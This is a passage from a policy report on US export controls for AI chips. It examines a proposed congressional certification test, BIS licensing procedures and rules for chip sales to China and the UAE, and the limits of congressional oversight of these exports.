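Comparing a buyer with its neighbors makes sense for fighters, which threaten what they can reach, but makes little sense for compute. A data center in Saudi Arabia can serve users on any continent, and nobody objects to Saudi chip purchases because Kuwait will fall behind. Congress is worried about the balance between the United States and China. A balance test could therefore help reviewers judge sales to China, but it would help very little with sales to partners.

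Mast's bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (H.R. 6875, U.S. Congress, 2025), contains such a test. The head of BIS would have to certify to two committees, at least 30 days before approving a license for a buyer from a country of concern, that the approval would not hurt the American advantage over that country, among other things. The bill measures this advantage in "total nationally-installed processing power capacity." BIS would also have to send the committees the analysis behind the certification without being asked, whereas under the AECA they have to request it.

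Like the rule on Israel's edge, the certification requires one named country to stay ahead. But the bill doesn't define the advantage, and the outcome of a review depends largely on that definition. Suppose the United States has 20 units of compute and China has 4. If China buys one more unit, the American lead falls from 16 units to 15 and the ratio falls from 5 to 4, so the advantage shrinks on either measure. Read literally, the certification would be impossible for a sale of any size to a buyer in China, and the review would amount to a ban.

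An official who wanted to approve the sale could read it more loosely. The official could argue that the United States would still be far ahead afterward, but that reasoning would justify almost any sale. The official could also argue that the sale adds nothing because Chinese companies would otherwise have bought the same capacity from Huawei, which is close to David Sacks's case for selling. That argument holds only if Chinese factories could have made the replacements, and Khawam's account of their limited output suggests that they could not, at least in the same numbers.

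"Nationally-installed" is also a strange criterion. The bill would require a license for a Chinese-headquartered company's data center in Malaysia, but chips installed there would not change China's national total. BIS could therefore certify the sale easily, even though a Chinese company would control the compute. Chips that American companies run abroad would also be left out of the American total.

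### Testing the certification with numbers

Suppose the Commerce Department licensed about 879,000 H200-class chips for China, a figure raised in the licensing debate. Each chip counts as one H100-equivalent because the H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, though it has more memory. Assume also that every chip runs in China and that none replaces a chip China would have obtained anyway.

How much compute each country already has is much less certain. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, of the capacity in its data on large computing clusters, the United States had about 75 percent and China about 15 percent, but those data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total. Epoch AI separately estimated that the world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, and companies have installed many more since.

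The table's hypothetical scenarios apply those shares to a world total of 15 million and then, as a rough allowance for growth in 2026, to 30 million. The last row keeps the higher total but lowers China's share to 5 percent, in case the cluster data overstate it.

| US stock (millions of H100-equivalents) | Chinese stock before the sale | US-China ratio before | US-China ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
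| 11.25 | 2.25 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 22.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 22.5 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 9.5 |

In the first row, the new ratio is 11.25 million divided by 3.129 million, which is China's old stock plus the new chips. The United States stays well ahead in every row, but China's capacity grows by 39 percent in the first, 20 percent in the second and 59 percent in the third.

The size of the American stock does not affect the percentage by which the ratio falls. If China starts with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the sale cuts the ratio by 37 percent whether the United States has 10 million or 50 million. The same sale would cut the ratio by a larger percentage if China started with less compute, and China's stock is the number American officials are least able to check.

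The calculation also assumes that the sale takes no chips from American buyers. If Nvidia could not make extra chips and the 879,000 would otherwise have gone to the United States, the ratio in the second row would be 5.2 without the sale and 4.2 with it. The bill would separately require BIS to certify that American buyers would not face a shortage.

A supporter of the sale could answer that the United States would soon make up the difference. If the American stock in the second row grew by half over a year, American companies would add another 879,000 H100-equivalents in about four weeks, restoring the old lead in absolute terms. Returning to a ratio of five would take about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, or nearly five months of growth, and longer if China kept building. This is a fair argument against treating one sale as decisive, but a weaker defense of approving such sales every year.

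### Why chips are harder to count than aircraft

AI compute is harder to count than fighter jets. Comparing 48 Saudi fighters with 50 Israeli ones leaves out pilots, maintenance and weapons, but nobody disputes the numbers. Private companies own most AI chips and have commercial reasons not to disclose information about them. China's total also includes smuggled chips and Huawei's, and outside estimates of both are rough. H.R. 6875 would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess Chinese chip production for fiscal year 2026. That would help, but production figures leave out imported chips and don't show how many older chips are still running.

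Location is a poor guide to use as well, since a Chinese company can rent capacity in another country without changing either national total.

Chips also lose value much faster than fighters. Israel received its first F-35s in 2016, and they are still its most advanced aircraft. Nvidia's B200 came out about two years after the H100 and can do more than twice as many calculations per second. Converting stocks to H100-equivalents accounts for the difference in speed, but not for the extra electricity an old chip uses for the same work, which may lead its owner to switch it off when power is short. A certification based on last year's stocks could be badly out of date by the time the chips arrived.

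A compute balance can still be useful despite these problems, but a yes-or-no certification is the wrong way to report it. BIS could instead give the committees a low and a high estimate of China's stock, the ratio before and after the sale under each, and the assumptions behind them. Members could then argue about the assumptions, and auditors could later check them against what happened.

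## How the Commerce Department licenses AI chip exports

Before BIS approves a chip sale, other departments can object, and they can take a dispute as far as the president. Congress has no formal part in this process, and the law keeps most of the record confidential.

### From application to decision

To sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai, Nvidia would file an application through the online system of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describing the chips, the parties and the intended use. Under *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, as it stood on March 1, 2026, BIS then has nine days to check the application, ask for anything missing, and either decide the case itself or refer it to other departments.

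The State, Defense and Energy departments may review any application. BIS controls advanced chips for "regional stability", one of the main concerns of both State and Defense. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If a department misses the deadline, the rules treat it as having no objection.

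When the departments disagree, the application can move up through three committees.

| Stage | Who decides | Days to decide | Days to appeal | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 | | 9 |
| Department review | State, Defense and Energy recommend | 30 | | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official | 14 | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 5 | 74 |
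| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Secretary of Commerce as chair | 11 | 5 | 90 |

The last appeal goes to the president, and the regulations set no deadline for a decision. President Clinton established this sequence in Executive Order 12981 in December 1995, and the regulations still followed it in March 2026.

Each appeal needs a more senior official's signature. If Defense lost its case against the Shanghai sale in the Operating Committee, an official confirmed by the Senate would have to sign the next appeal, and the Secretary of Defense would have to sign the one after that. This stops a department from stalling exports over minor objections, but it also means that a well-founded objection can be dropped because the secretary has more urgent work. In an arms sale review, by contrast, one ranking member of a committee can delay the sale for months without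 giving a legal reason.

Commerce has an advantage in these disputes because its own official, the chair of the Operating Committee, decides the first round alone. In June 2026 Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, proposed changing that for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the committee to decide such cases by majority vote, and the chair would decide only if there was no majority. State, Defense and Energy could then together outvote Commerce and block a sale, but a two-two split would still leave the decision to Commerce.

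A license review can take longer than the 90-day limit because the count pauses while BIS waits for an applicant to answer questions or agree to conditions, while American officials check on the buyer abroad, and while the State Department seeks assurances from the buyer's government. An Nvidia spokesman said the review of the company's H200 sales to China took more than half a year.

Staff shortages probably contribute to the delays. BIS has lost 101 employees, 19 percent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis described in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Bloomberg's sources also said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, insisted on personally examining nearly every application and told companies to call him to get a license approved. If so, companies can make their case directly to the head of BIS, an option the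 written procedure does not mention.

If BIS decides to refuse the Shanghai sale, it must tell Nvidia why and what changes, if any, might get the application approved. Nvidia then has 20 days to respond. If BIS approves, the license covers only the chips, buyers and uses that Nvidia described, and it is void from the start if Nvidia lied or concealed a material fact.

### Presumption of denial and case-by-case review

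The regulations also set the standard officials use to review an application. Under a presumption of denial, they should refuse unless they have a good reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the facts of each sale without a presumption either way. The departments' rights and deadlines are the same under both policies.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strong a reason an applicant needs to overcome the presumption. In June 2026, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed that BIS publish the standards its officers should apply. McCaul's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have BIS send them to Congress a week before publication.

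Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In a letter to Kessler quoted by Fox News, Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to "the President directing you to approve licenses". BIS announced the new policy on January 13, and its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the policy as following from the president's announcement. The president thus decided that China could buy the H200 before any department had reviewed an application under the new policy, though departments could still object to particular buyers and quantities.

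### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, moved chips to case-by-case review if their total processing performance is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has values of about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X has values of about 20,900 and 6,000, just under the first limit, so BIS probably chose the limits to fit products already on the market.

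The chips also had to be on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This makes it harder for a company to design a new chip for China that falls just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier rules. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are far above the limits.

Licensing depends on both where the chips will be and who will own them. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia applied to send the same H200s to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, it would still face a presumption of denial. The rule is therefore easier on chips that add to the stock in China than on chips a Chinese company would run abroad.

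#### The 50 percent cap

An applicant must show that its exports of a chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. The count runs from the chip's first sale to the application date. BIS measures both amounts in total processing performance, but this gives the same result as counting chips because both amounts are of the same product. If American customers had received 2 million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 1 million to China.

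The cap is generous in some respects. It compares sales of only one chip model and doesn't account for the compute China already has or the other chips it is buying. It also rises as American companies buy more. In the example, the United States would have twice as many H200s as China, a much smaller lead than the five-to-one lead in all AI chips that Epoch AI's cluster data suggested. American companies can also buy Blackwell chips, so their overall lead would be larger than two to one.

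BIS said the conditions were meant to keep the buying country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States in a way that would harm national security. A sale that narrowed China's gap with the United States but left it far behind could meet that aim and still fail the certification in Mast's bill.

#### Supply and customers

The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The second promise is hard to make with confidence because TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production lines. While Americans are waiting for Blackwell, making new H200s for China could well use capacity needed for Blackwell. Selling H200s that Nvidia already has in stock would avoid the problem.

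Most of the other certifications concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign companies that generally need a license to receive American goods. Barred military users may not rent the chips remotely either. A cloud company must explain how it checks its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may pass the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of a model trained on them to users not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

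These checks depend partly on how well BIS maintains its lists. Meeks complained in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List since October. Shepardson and Freifeld, covering the July hearing for Reuters, reported that the department had also held off on adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others that officials had flagged as security risks. An exporter can truthfully certify that a buyer is not on the list even when officials think it should be.

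An application can get case-by-case review before the certifications are complete if the exporter commits to submitting them before shipping. BIS's ability to verify the certifications about a buyer in China depends on monitoring after delivery.

#### Testing and the tariff

Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must choose a sample of the chips and test it in the United States. The lab checks that their processing performance, memory and connections to other chips are no better than the exporter stated in its application. This guards against an exporter sending more powerful chips than BIS approved, but provides no information about the customer.

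*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, where the importer pays a 25 percent tariff, before they can go to China. The tariff is a separate measure that the administration announced at about the same time. Trump had said in December that the government would take 25 percent of the sales revenue, but ECRA forbids it to charge fees for handling license applications. The firm suggested that the tariff might be a way to collect the money without breaking that ban.

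The arrangement gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. A department that opposes a sale on security grounds now has to argue against Nvidia and also for giving up the revenue. Preventing that pressure seems a good reason to forbid license fees.

### What the House committee disclosed

BIS expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that companies had sought to send 3.4 million AI chips to China under the rule and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee called this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

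The Commerce Department approved 879,868 AI chips for export to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered chips including the H200 and the MI325X. Because the MI325X does about a third more arithmetic per second than the H200, the approved chips add up to somewhat more than 879,868 H100-equivalents.

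Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gave figures for four buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they account for about 31 percent of the total. Reuters had reported in May that around ten Chinese firms had approval to buy the H200, and its sources named ByteDance, TikTok's owner, among them.

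All four companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said their share of the approvals "calls into question" whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risks. But the Pentagon's list and BIS's rules use different definitions, so a listed company does not automatically count as a military end user under the EAR. Bloomberg Law found that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, but Tencent was already on it, having been listed in January 2025. BIS had at least to consider whether a company the Pentagon had listed should receive 150,000 chips, and the public does not know how it answered that question.

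The records also raise doubts about how applicants judge their own customers. Every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk that the chips would be diverted to someone else as "low". Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. Inquisitr, citing CNBC, said the New York Times had found that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast left open whether BIS had approved sales through them. Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and authorized by BIS.

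Supporters of the process can point to the low approval rate. BIS cleared about 26 percent of the 3.4 million chips that companies requested, and the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon saw no sign that it was approving everything. Some of the remaining 2.5 million may have been awaiting a decision. The 50 percent cap may also partly explain the low rate, since it would have ruled out sending all 3.4 million unless American customers had received at least 6.8 million of the same models.

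Rasgon also called H200 sales to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That may be true of Nvidia's revenue, but if all the approved chips arrived, they would increase China's compute by roughly 20% to 60%, based on the earlier range of estimates for its existing stock.

#### How many chips arrived

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than BIS approved. On February 24, a Commerce official told the committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The disclosed records list the chips as "approved, not shipped" as of May 11. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that the records do not confirm any deliveries. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few".

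Sales then picked up. In November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chip sales in China. If each chip sold for $25,000 to $40,000, that is 60,000 to 96,000 chips, or about 7 to 11 percent of the number approved. The estimate is rough because it leaves out AMD's chips and any sales in other quarters. By November 19, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

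Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, attributed the low deliveries to Beijing, which he said had not authorized the imports. If he is right, the Chinese government did more than the license conditions to limit the flow of chips, and it could reverse its decision on its own.

### What Congress can see

The committee already had a way to get this information. Section 1761(h) of ECRA protects license applications and related data from public disclosure because they contain companies' trade secrets and reveal who is buying what. But the chair or ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction over export controls can ask BIS for the data, and BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) says the bureau honors such requests. The ranking member, who leads the minority, can therefore get license data without the majority's help. In the committee's *BIS Oversight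 Request Renewal* (2023), the ranking member asked BIS for quarterly information on certain license applications.

Committee members must keep the data confidential unless the committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. Mast's committee voted to release the documents on that ground. Kessler had said in July that Commerce had already given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, so some members could have known about the applications months before the public did. However, they could not use the details to build support for a policy change.

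The committee had released license data before, in less detail. McCaul published figures showing that BIS had approved *more than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* in China between January and March 2022. The figures were totals for companies on the Entity List. The committee approved their release on a bipartisan basis. That release and the one in November 2026 show that Congress can force disclosure of the executive branch's licensing decisions, but both came months after BIS made the decisions.

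Since August 2025, the Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act has also required Commerce to report to Congress each year on license applications involving buyers who are in arms-embargoed countries and on either the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users. The January rule keeps such buyers out of case-by-case review, so most H200 sales to China will probably not appear in these reports.

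Even with the data, a committee would struggle to judge how carefully officials reviewed a sale. The disclosed records show what companies requested and what BIS approved, but not whether Defense objected to the Tencent license or whether anyone estimated how much the chips would add to China's compute. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that decisions involve several agencies, while Meeks said the approvals appeared to have had "little scrutiny". The departments' written recommendations would show which account is more accurate.

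### Where Commerce already gives notice

Commerce does notify Congress before it issues some other licenses, most clearly those for major defense equipment in the 600 series. According to CustomsMobile's *Prior notifications to Congress of Exports of “600 Series Major Defense Equipment”*, the rule in force in February 2026 required notice when a contract included at least $14 million of such equipment, or $25 million for exports to a group of close partners. The exporter must supply the signed contract. Commerce need not send a notice if the State Department has notified Congress about the same equipment.

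A separate rule requires 30 days' notice before Commerce licenses certain exports to countries that the State Department says support terrorism. In March 2026, the regulations listed these countries as Iran, North Korea and Syria. The rule applies to any item on the Commerce list that the Secretary of State finds could contribute significantly to such a country's military potential. It could therefore cover an AI chip, though BIS is unlikely to license one for any of the three.

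BIS created a third notice, for semiautomatic firearms, in 2022. The Congressional Research Service described it in 2024, but it no longer exists. The Arms Control Association pointed out when it was created that Congress would learn of these exports but, unlike with arms sales, would have no special legal procedure for disapproving them.

The Trump administration abolished the firearms notice on September 30, 2025, as part of a wider reversal of Biden-era firearms rules (Thompson Hine, *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule and Revises ECCNs for Firearms*, 2025). BIS's *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) cited manufacturers' estimates that the Biden-era restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. By January 2026, the section of the regulations that had contained the notice was empty (CustomsMobile, *Special Reporting and Notification*).

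Commerce could add a notice to Congress for chips to its existing process without much trouble. The 90-day clock already stops while Congress considers a 600-series sale, and about 100 extra applications a year would produce a manageable number of notices. Making the requirement last would be harder. The firearms notice existed only in Commerce's regulations, so the department was able to end it after a little over three years without a vote in Congress. The 600-series notice has a basis in the AECA, so Commerce cannot abolish it alone. A notice for chips would need a similar basis in law to survive an administration that opposed it.

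## Chip exports to partner countries without a license for each sale

Many large chip exports need no license, so a notice to Congress tied to licensing would miss them. A cloud company can send billions of dollars of AI chips to its data centers in Germany or Japan without applying for a license. Officials made the important decision earlier, when they chose which countries would need licenses.

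The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to advanced chips going almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* that it then required licenses only for exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data center in Germany would therefore still need a license, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

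Group D:4 is for countries that raise concerns about missile technology. It included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so both needed licenses that most American allies did not.

### The 2025 agreement and the first licenses

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, a state-backed AI company, leads the project locally. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips with a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the finished campus could hold about 1.75 million chips.

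The campus was part of a framework agreement between the two governments. The Emirates promised to match the campus with investment in American AI infrastructure. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) described the campus as meeting "robust US security standards". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a news release that the agreement contained strong guarantees against diversion, according to The National (2025).

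Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* put the framework's quota at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* noted that G42 stood to get far more compute than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. A Reuters report carried by KFGO later valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion. At that price, a full year's quota would cost around $14 billion, more than the $10.4 billion the United States wanted for 50 F-35s in 2020.

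BIS still had to license the chips. In October 2025 it approved several billion dollars' worth for American customers with projects in the Emirates, including Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) reported that Microsoft had secured licenses for chips equivalent to more than 60,400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, or about 19,000 H100s. Microsoft had also received licenses under the Biden administration and credited them to its work to meet cybersecurity and national security requirements.

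G42 itself had to wait until November, when the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for it and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says both approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It does not list the requirements, and BIS was still discussing them with the companies when the department announced the approvals.

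G42's first batch of chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework. That is slow for a buyer the president had personally welcomed, and the delay is the best argument for replacing individual licenses with a list. But the executive branch caused the delay, which Just Security attributed to opaque deals and bureaucratic infighting. Congress had no formal role. On the usual arms-sale timetable, its private and formal reviews would have added 50 to 70 days.

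### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS replaced this arrangement with a rule that took effect the same day. The rule removed the Emirates from group D:4 and from D:3, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, and added the country to A:5, the favored group that includes longstanding NATO allies.

That change alone would have let exporters ship chips to every ordinary buyer in the Emirates without a license, because the license requirement for D:4 does not apply to countries in A:5. BIS therefore wrote a separate requirement for the Emirates, under which exporters still need a license for AI chips unless the recipient and all end users are approved. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* also stresses that the new country group alone does not remove the need for a license.

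The approved buyers are in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR.

| Approved buyer | AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under a license exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

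Strategic Trade Authorization, the license exception in the third column, covers some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. The government's approval does not cover state-owned companies or contractors, so G42 needed its own entry.

Eastland and King pointed out in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the list sets no limit on quantity. The framework's 500,000 chips a year would have been a very loose cap, but officials could have compared deliveries against it.

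Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments can object to an ordinary license for 1,000 chips and appeal if they lose, but they have no formal role in a listing decision that could let a company buy a million.

BIS justified the upgrade by citing the Emirates' status as a Major Defense Partner of the United States since September 2024 and their help in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cited their good export control system and their investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS added that the Emirates had reaffirmed their promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. The published rule does not make chip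 deliveries depend on that investment.

BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by about 50 a year, saving exporters 25 hours of paperwork and $950.

### Two orders from the same government

Suppose the Emirati defense ministry buys $500 million of air-defense missiles from the US government and, in the same month, orders $2 billion of Blackwell servers for its own data center. At the price Reuters gives, the server order would contain up to 70,000 chips.

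| | Missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the order | State Department | None needed |
| Formal notice to Congress | Required above $14 million | None |
| Waiting period | 30 days, unless the president declares an emergency | None |
| Finding on Israel's military edge | Required | None |
| Information the government must publish | Buyer and usually the price and quantity | None |

Congress would know more about the missiles than about the chips even under an emergency waiver, because the president would still have to send it a notice of the missile sale. To learn about the chips, members would have to rely on the press or a company's announcement.

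Some of this difference is arguably justified. Missiles are weapons however they are used, while the ministry might use its servers for payroll and translation. It could also rent much the same capacity from an American company in Abu Dhabi. But it could use the servers for targeting or surveillance too, and nobody has to ask how it plans to use them before the chips are exported.

### Objections and the administration's answers

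Chris McGuire, the former official who questioned the approvals for Chinese buyers, warned that the Emirates would become a "backdoor for China". Chinese companies could get smuggled chips or rent chips remotely. Critics worry most about G42, which used to have close ties to Huawei but has since tried to distance itself from the company.

The administration argues that the Emirates have earned some trust. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a House committee in February 2026 that the Emirati government had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China. He also praised G42's plan to track its chips cryptographically and verify their users, which he said could give American policymakers "total transparency" (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). If the plan works as Helberg described, officials would learn more from it than from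 most license conditions. But it is voluntary, and BIS did not make it a condition of G42's place on the list.

Just Security objected that listing G42 removed the limits on Chinese customers' remote access, because BIS had imposed those limits through licenses. That was a serious gap in July, but BIS has since closed much of it. Since November 19, exporters anywhere have needed a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100-equivalents, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This control is in Part 744 of the EAR, which a place on the Emirati list does not override, so it also covers G42 and the American cloud companies in Abu Dhabi.

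Critics also doubt that the United States got much in return for the upgrade. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to turn G42 into an American company with mostly American investors, which would make it easier for Washington to oversee. Apart from that promise, Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. The investment promises were not new either. The matching commitment dates from the May 2025 framework, and Helberg was already citing the Emirates' wider pledge of $1.4 trillion five months before the rule.

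Those investments may still be valuable. Helberg credited Emirati money with helping to revive two American chip companies, GlobalFoundries and Cerebras, and the chief executive of Cerebras welcomed the July rule. But the United States gave up leverage by granting access in advance. It could have released chips in stages as the investments arrived. The Commerce Department reportedly did something similar in 2025, when it pressed the Emirates to fulfill their pledges before approving sales. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had warned that without sustained American leverage the Gulf partnerships could end up American in name only.

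McGuire also complained that exports to the Emirates would worsen the U.S. chip shortage. BIS said the rule would not compromise the American buildout, but did not require exporters to show this. Nvidia must certify that its H200 sales to China will not delay American orders, but it has no such duty when it sells newer and scarcer Blackwell chips to G42.

The conflict-of-interest objection concerns the president's family. According to a news report reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, Aryam Investment, bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. Months later the administration approved chip exports to G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. When House Democrats raised the purchase, Helberg defended the Emirates as an "incredibly important partner" and investor.

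The timing does not prove that the investment led to the chip approval, because Humain received permission for the same number of chips on the same day and the administration had strategic reasons for courting both countries. The July rule's treatment of MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, is harder to explain. BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX but gave no reason. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported that the firm had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Lutnick to testify about the rule.

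The disclosures that Congress receives about arms sales would probably not have settled the matter, since they cover fees and commissions paid to win an order, while Aryam's purchase was an investment in a separate business. But officials would at least have had to justify each sale to Congress in writing.

BIS's published reasons also leave out the danger to the data centers. Iran attacked data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates early in the war. As of July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. Just Security calculated that a six-month construction delay, higher shipping costs and war insurance would probably make a data center in the Emirates less profitable than one in the United States. G42 may therefore buy far fewer chips than the rule allows.

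### Saudi Arabia and the November rule

Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade. It was in group D:4 when BIS confirmed the license requirement for that group in November, so exporters still need a license to send AI chips to Humain. In October, the company added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That would be enough power for roughly 29,000 Blackwell chips.

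Humain also works with the Chinese developer MiniMax, which developed the Arabic-language model Humain announced in September, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). Buying a model from MiniMax does not give it any chips, but if MiniMax wanted to train its next model on Humain's American hardware, the November rule would require a license above the 12-million threshold.

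The November rule also introduced license requirements for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cited a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the requirement if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule.

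According to a BIS press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, but the requirements are already in force.

### What officials can still review

Being on the Emirati list covers only the buyer's own use of the chips. If G42 sold 5,000 of its chips to an unlisted company in Dubai, that company would become the end user and the transfer would need a license. Sending them to a data center in Malaysia would also require a license, under the November rule. Part 744's restrictions on particular users and uses still apply, so a listed buyer cannot pass chips to a Chinese military company.

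These checks work only if someone reports a change or BIS discovers one. BIS has an export control officer in the Emirates and can consult shipping records, but it can't learn from them what a buyer plans to do with the chips. The House committee could reveal Tencent's approvals in November because Nvidia and AMD had filed license applications with information about the customers. For G42's license-free purchases, the committee would have no applications to request.

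Congress could ask for notice when BIS adds a buyer to the list. Members could then object before the first shipment without holding up each later one, and there would be few enough cases to examine properly. They would not learn from the notice how much the buyer later bought.

BIS can also quickly remove a buyer or shorten its approval, because the law exempts these rules from advance public comment. The only review already scheduled is of G42 and Core42. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise, and if they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

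## Bills that would give Congress a review of chip exports

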